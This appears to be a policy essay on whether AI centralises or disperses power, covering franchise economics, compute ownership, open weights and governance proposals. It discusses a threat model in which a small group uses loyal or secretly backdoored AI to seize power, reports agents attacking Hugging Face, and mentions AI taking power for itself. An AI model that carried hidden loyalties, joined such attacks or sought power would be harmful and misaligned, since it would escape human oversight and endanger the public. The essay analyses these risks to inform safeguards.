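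These cases show that better information can move decisions to the centre. But most of them predate modern AI, and chains also grew for other reasons, such as buying in bulk. The newer evidence is limited. Anthropic let one of its models run a small shop, which failed to make a profit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that the trends so far may not predict the effects of stronger AI.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move away from the centre. In many franchises, local routines are written in a manual, while headquarters' skill in marketing and supply is hard to copy. A café owner with good AI could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals using AI matched teams without it.

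In the model's terms, he expects AI to raise α. If it raised α from 0.2 to 0.5 while λ stayed at 2, the condition for central ownership would no longer hold. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can weaken the case for central ownership when headquarters' own knowledge becomes transferable, but they expect the gains from coordination to outweigh this effect wherever businesses depend closely on one another. Neither side has measured how AI changes λ or α, so the disagreement is still open.

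Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly, and notes that 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024. But people can use a service without having any say in its price or rules. He recognizes this problem, since he says the result depends partly on competition among developers and on whether regulators allow open models.

### Whether a few people could seize power

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a more alarming argument, that a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. It can be set out in five premises:

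1. People who seize power illegally have needed many others to help them, and those others could refuse.
2. AI could do enough of this work to make most of the helpers unnecessary.
3. A few people could make such AI loyal to them, or keep others from having anything as good.
4. Somebody in that position would try to seize power.
5. Nobody else would stop them in time.

There is good historical evidence for the premise that people need helpers to seize power. A general who plans a coup needs officers to pass on orders and soldiers to obey them, and coups have collapsed because they refused. A ruler with an army of loyal machines would not face that risk.

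AI cannot yet replace most of these people. Someone still has to occupy the streets and ministries, and armies have few robots that could do it. AI is closer to replacing hackers. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A group that could direct such agents would have a larger hacking force than many governments can hire.

A head of state could openly order military AI that obeyed him personally, or an engineer might secretly train a loyalty into a model that the army and the civil service later adopted. But some of those agents refused to take part, and Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. Such refusals could partly provide the check on power that disobedient soldiers provided in the past, unless the plotters control training and can train the refusals out.

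Plotters would also have the same trouble controlling AI that OpenAI had in July. Anyone who armed such agents and removed the people who might restrain them would make it easier for the AI to take power for itself. This risk might discourage a careful plotter, but it shouldn't reassure everyone else much.

Keeping others from having equally good AI looks difficult at present. Several American developers are close together at the frontier, and the best open-weight models are only months behind. A developer would be more likely to manage this if AI did most AI research, because a lead of a few months might then grow much larger before anyone caught up.

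The premise about motive holds if even one ambitious person is in the right position. Whether others could stop that person depends on who it is. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so a cloud company that discovered a plot by someone at either company could switch off the machines. But a president behind the plot might order the cloud company to keep them running.

This argument depends only partly on hosting. Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's exclusive access and lets outsiders look for hidden loyalties, but the developer has exclusive access before release either way. The argument is therefore mainly a reason to watch what companies and governments do with AI in private. It is much weaker as a forecast, since a coup of this kind requires all the premises to be true.

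### The case for dispersal and its costs

One response to the risk of concentrated power is to make sure that no group gets far ahead of the others. Barak (2026), in *All Watched Over*, compares today's AI to the mainframe computers of the 1960s, which many people on the left saw as part of the military establishment. California hobbyists wanted small, cheap machines, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Barak doesn't expect hardware to solve the problem this time, because AI improves with more computing and has been moving into ever larger data centres. He thinks people can still choose how to distribute AI's power.

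Barak works on AI safety and accepts that the risks are real, but he distrusts safety as a reason for putting one party in charge. There were Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was tracking terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance, but Barak thinks in hindsight that the loss of freedom was not worth it. He concludes that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", including the AI itself.

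Schneier and Sanders go further and call concentrated wealth and power the greatest risk that AI poses to society. They see the safety debate as largely marketing, because AI companies profit from the idea that their products are dangerously powerful. That profit does give developers a motive to exaggerate, but it doesn't show that the dangers are imaginary. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, was a real attack on another company's systems.

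The main objection to dispersal is that attackers also get the models and can strip the safeguards from published weights. Goldfarb counts cyberattacks and advanced weapons among the risks of the decentralization he expects. Dispersal also makes any limit that governments might later agree on harder to enforce, because they would have to check everyone who holds a model instead of a few companies.

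Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has a 1% chance of misusing it in a given year, independently of the others:

| Holders | Chance that at least one misuses it |
|---|---|
| **1** | 1% |
| **5** | 5% |
| **500** | 99% |

The table shows the number of incidents but not their size. A single holder who turns against everyone else may be impossible to resist, while one of 500 would face 499 others with equally good tools. Those others can often limit the damage from fraud or hacking, but they would have a much harder time with an engineered virus, which spreads however many people have a good model. The case for giving many people a model is therefore stronger if it is good at writing and coding than if it could help design a pathogen.

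A dozen competing companies under effective laws would also prevent a monopoly, so Barak's principle does not require everyone to hold the weights. Having twelve holders instead of one removes much of the danger of a takeover. Expanding from there to a million mostly adds freedom for users, along with more opportunities for attackers.

### Who owns the computers

Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to estimates by Epoch AI. Google holds around a quarter of the capacity sold since 2022. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that about three-quarters of Google's share comes from chips Google designed, so Google depends less on Nvidia than the others do. These figures omit some chips and compare the rest by their top speed, but only very large errors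 would change the finding that ownership is concentrated.

Individual sites are less dominant. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the 60 or so largest AI data centres, some still under construction, account for about 27% of the world's capacity. Only three of them are in China.

The companies that build the best-known models often don't own the machines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity each of five developers was using in December 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes whose machines they use:

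| | Capacity used (likely range) | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 1.7 million (1.3–2.2) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| **Google DeepMind** | 1.6 million (1.0–2.5) | Google |
| **Anthropic** | 1.2 million (0.8–1.7) | Amazon, Google |
| **Meta Superintelligence Labs** | 1.0 million (0.6–1.6) | Meta |
| **SpaceXAI, maker of Grok** | 0.6 million (0.6–0.7) | SpaceX |

No developer was far ahead of all the others, which is evidence against a monopoly so far. But Google rents machines to its competitor Anthropic, and SpaceX now rents capacity to both. The owners of the machines can earn money, and perhaps exert pressure, whichever developer has the best model. The leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI capacity, though Epoch AI thinks their share could grow a lot within a few years.

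David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in 2024 that open AI does little to change this concentration by itself. Outsiders can reuse an open model, but they still need computing power, data, skilled labour and software tools, and a few large companies control much of these resources. Openness can even strengthen those companies when outsiders improve their models for free or get used to building with their tools.

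Amazon's release of Ergo fits this argument well, since it brings customers to the machines Amazon rents out. Open models have also become harder to rebuild. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that, on the platform it studied, the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

Whether open weights disperse power depends on which power one means:

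| Who can... | Closed model on its developer's service | Open-weight model on rented machines | Open-weight model on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refuse a customer** | Developer | Host, but the customer can move | Nobody |
| **Read the customer's work** | Developer | Host, if it keeps or checks requests | Nobody else |
| **Change the model's answers** | Developer, for everyone | Each host, for its own customers | User |
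| **Build a much better successor** | Developer and a few rivals | Developer and a few rivals | Developer and a few rivals |

Widder, Whittaker and West are right about the last row. Fine-tuning a published model is cheap, but developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People who rely on open weights therefore need wealthy developers to keep publishing them, and Meta's changes of policy show that they can't count on this.

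The other rows show that open weights still change a good deal for customers. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have also shown that developers outside the five largest owners of chips can produce strong models and give them away. Open weights spread control over how existing models are used much more than control over the development of future ones.

### Keeping hosting while dividing control

Competition between hosted providers is the existing remedy for concentrated power. It works best against high prices and unfair refusals, provided that customers can easily move their data and software, which a law could require providers to allow. It is less useful for safety, because customers can press a provider to weaken its checks, as Anthropic's customers did over record-keeping. Several developers may also depend on the same cloud company, so competing models do not always run on independent sources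 of computing.

Rights of access could protect customers who have no other provider to turn to. A general right to use any model would stop providers from turning away criminals. But a narrower rule could require a provider to give a business notice and reasons before cutting it off, and to allow an appeal to someone outside the company. The rule would need an exception for urgent cases, such as an attack in progress, where the business could appeal after being cut off.

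Schneier and Sanders propose a tax on AI computing and support Public AI, meaning systems developed under public control for public benefit. A public programme would struggle to match the scale of private investment. Epoch AI projects that the largest cloud and technology companies will spend $770 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. A programme with $1 billion a year could cover about nine days of Anthropic's current spending on computing. At $2 per chip per hour, though, the same money would rent nearly 600 systems like the 96-chip one LMSYS used to run DeepSeek's models. That budget could give universities, hospitals and small firms a dependable service based on open weights, but it could not build a rival to the best closed models. Unless the programme were protected from the government that funds it, it would only move control from a company to a minister.

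Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* doubts that small communities could run their own AI, because someone would still have to pay for shared machines, set standards and settle disputes. It recommends many overlapping checks on how people use hosted models. A medical board could refuse to certify clinics that use an unsafe tool, an insurer could charge them more, and a hospital's purchasing office could reject the product. This approach is based on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources. In eastern Spain, for example, farmers' associations divide each canal's water, and a court in Valencia has settled disputes between them for centuries.

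Professional bodies such as medical boards know their own fields better than a central regulator does, and a developer would find it hard to capture all of them. But they may call a useful tool unsafe to protect their members' jobs. A bigger limitation, as the Cosmos Institute concedes, is that they cannot break up the concentration of power among the companies that build frontier models; a medical board, for example, never sees a model that its developer uses only internally.

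Preventing a seizure of power requires checks inside the companies that host the models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to audit models for secret loyalties and to share access to powerful capabilities with several independent institutions, so that no small group has sole access. A developer could also require several people to approve any change to a model's training, and keep records that none of them could alter. Each institution with access gives thieves another route to the model, but sharing a hosted model with ten institutions is much easier to reverse than publishing its weights.
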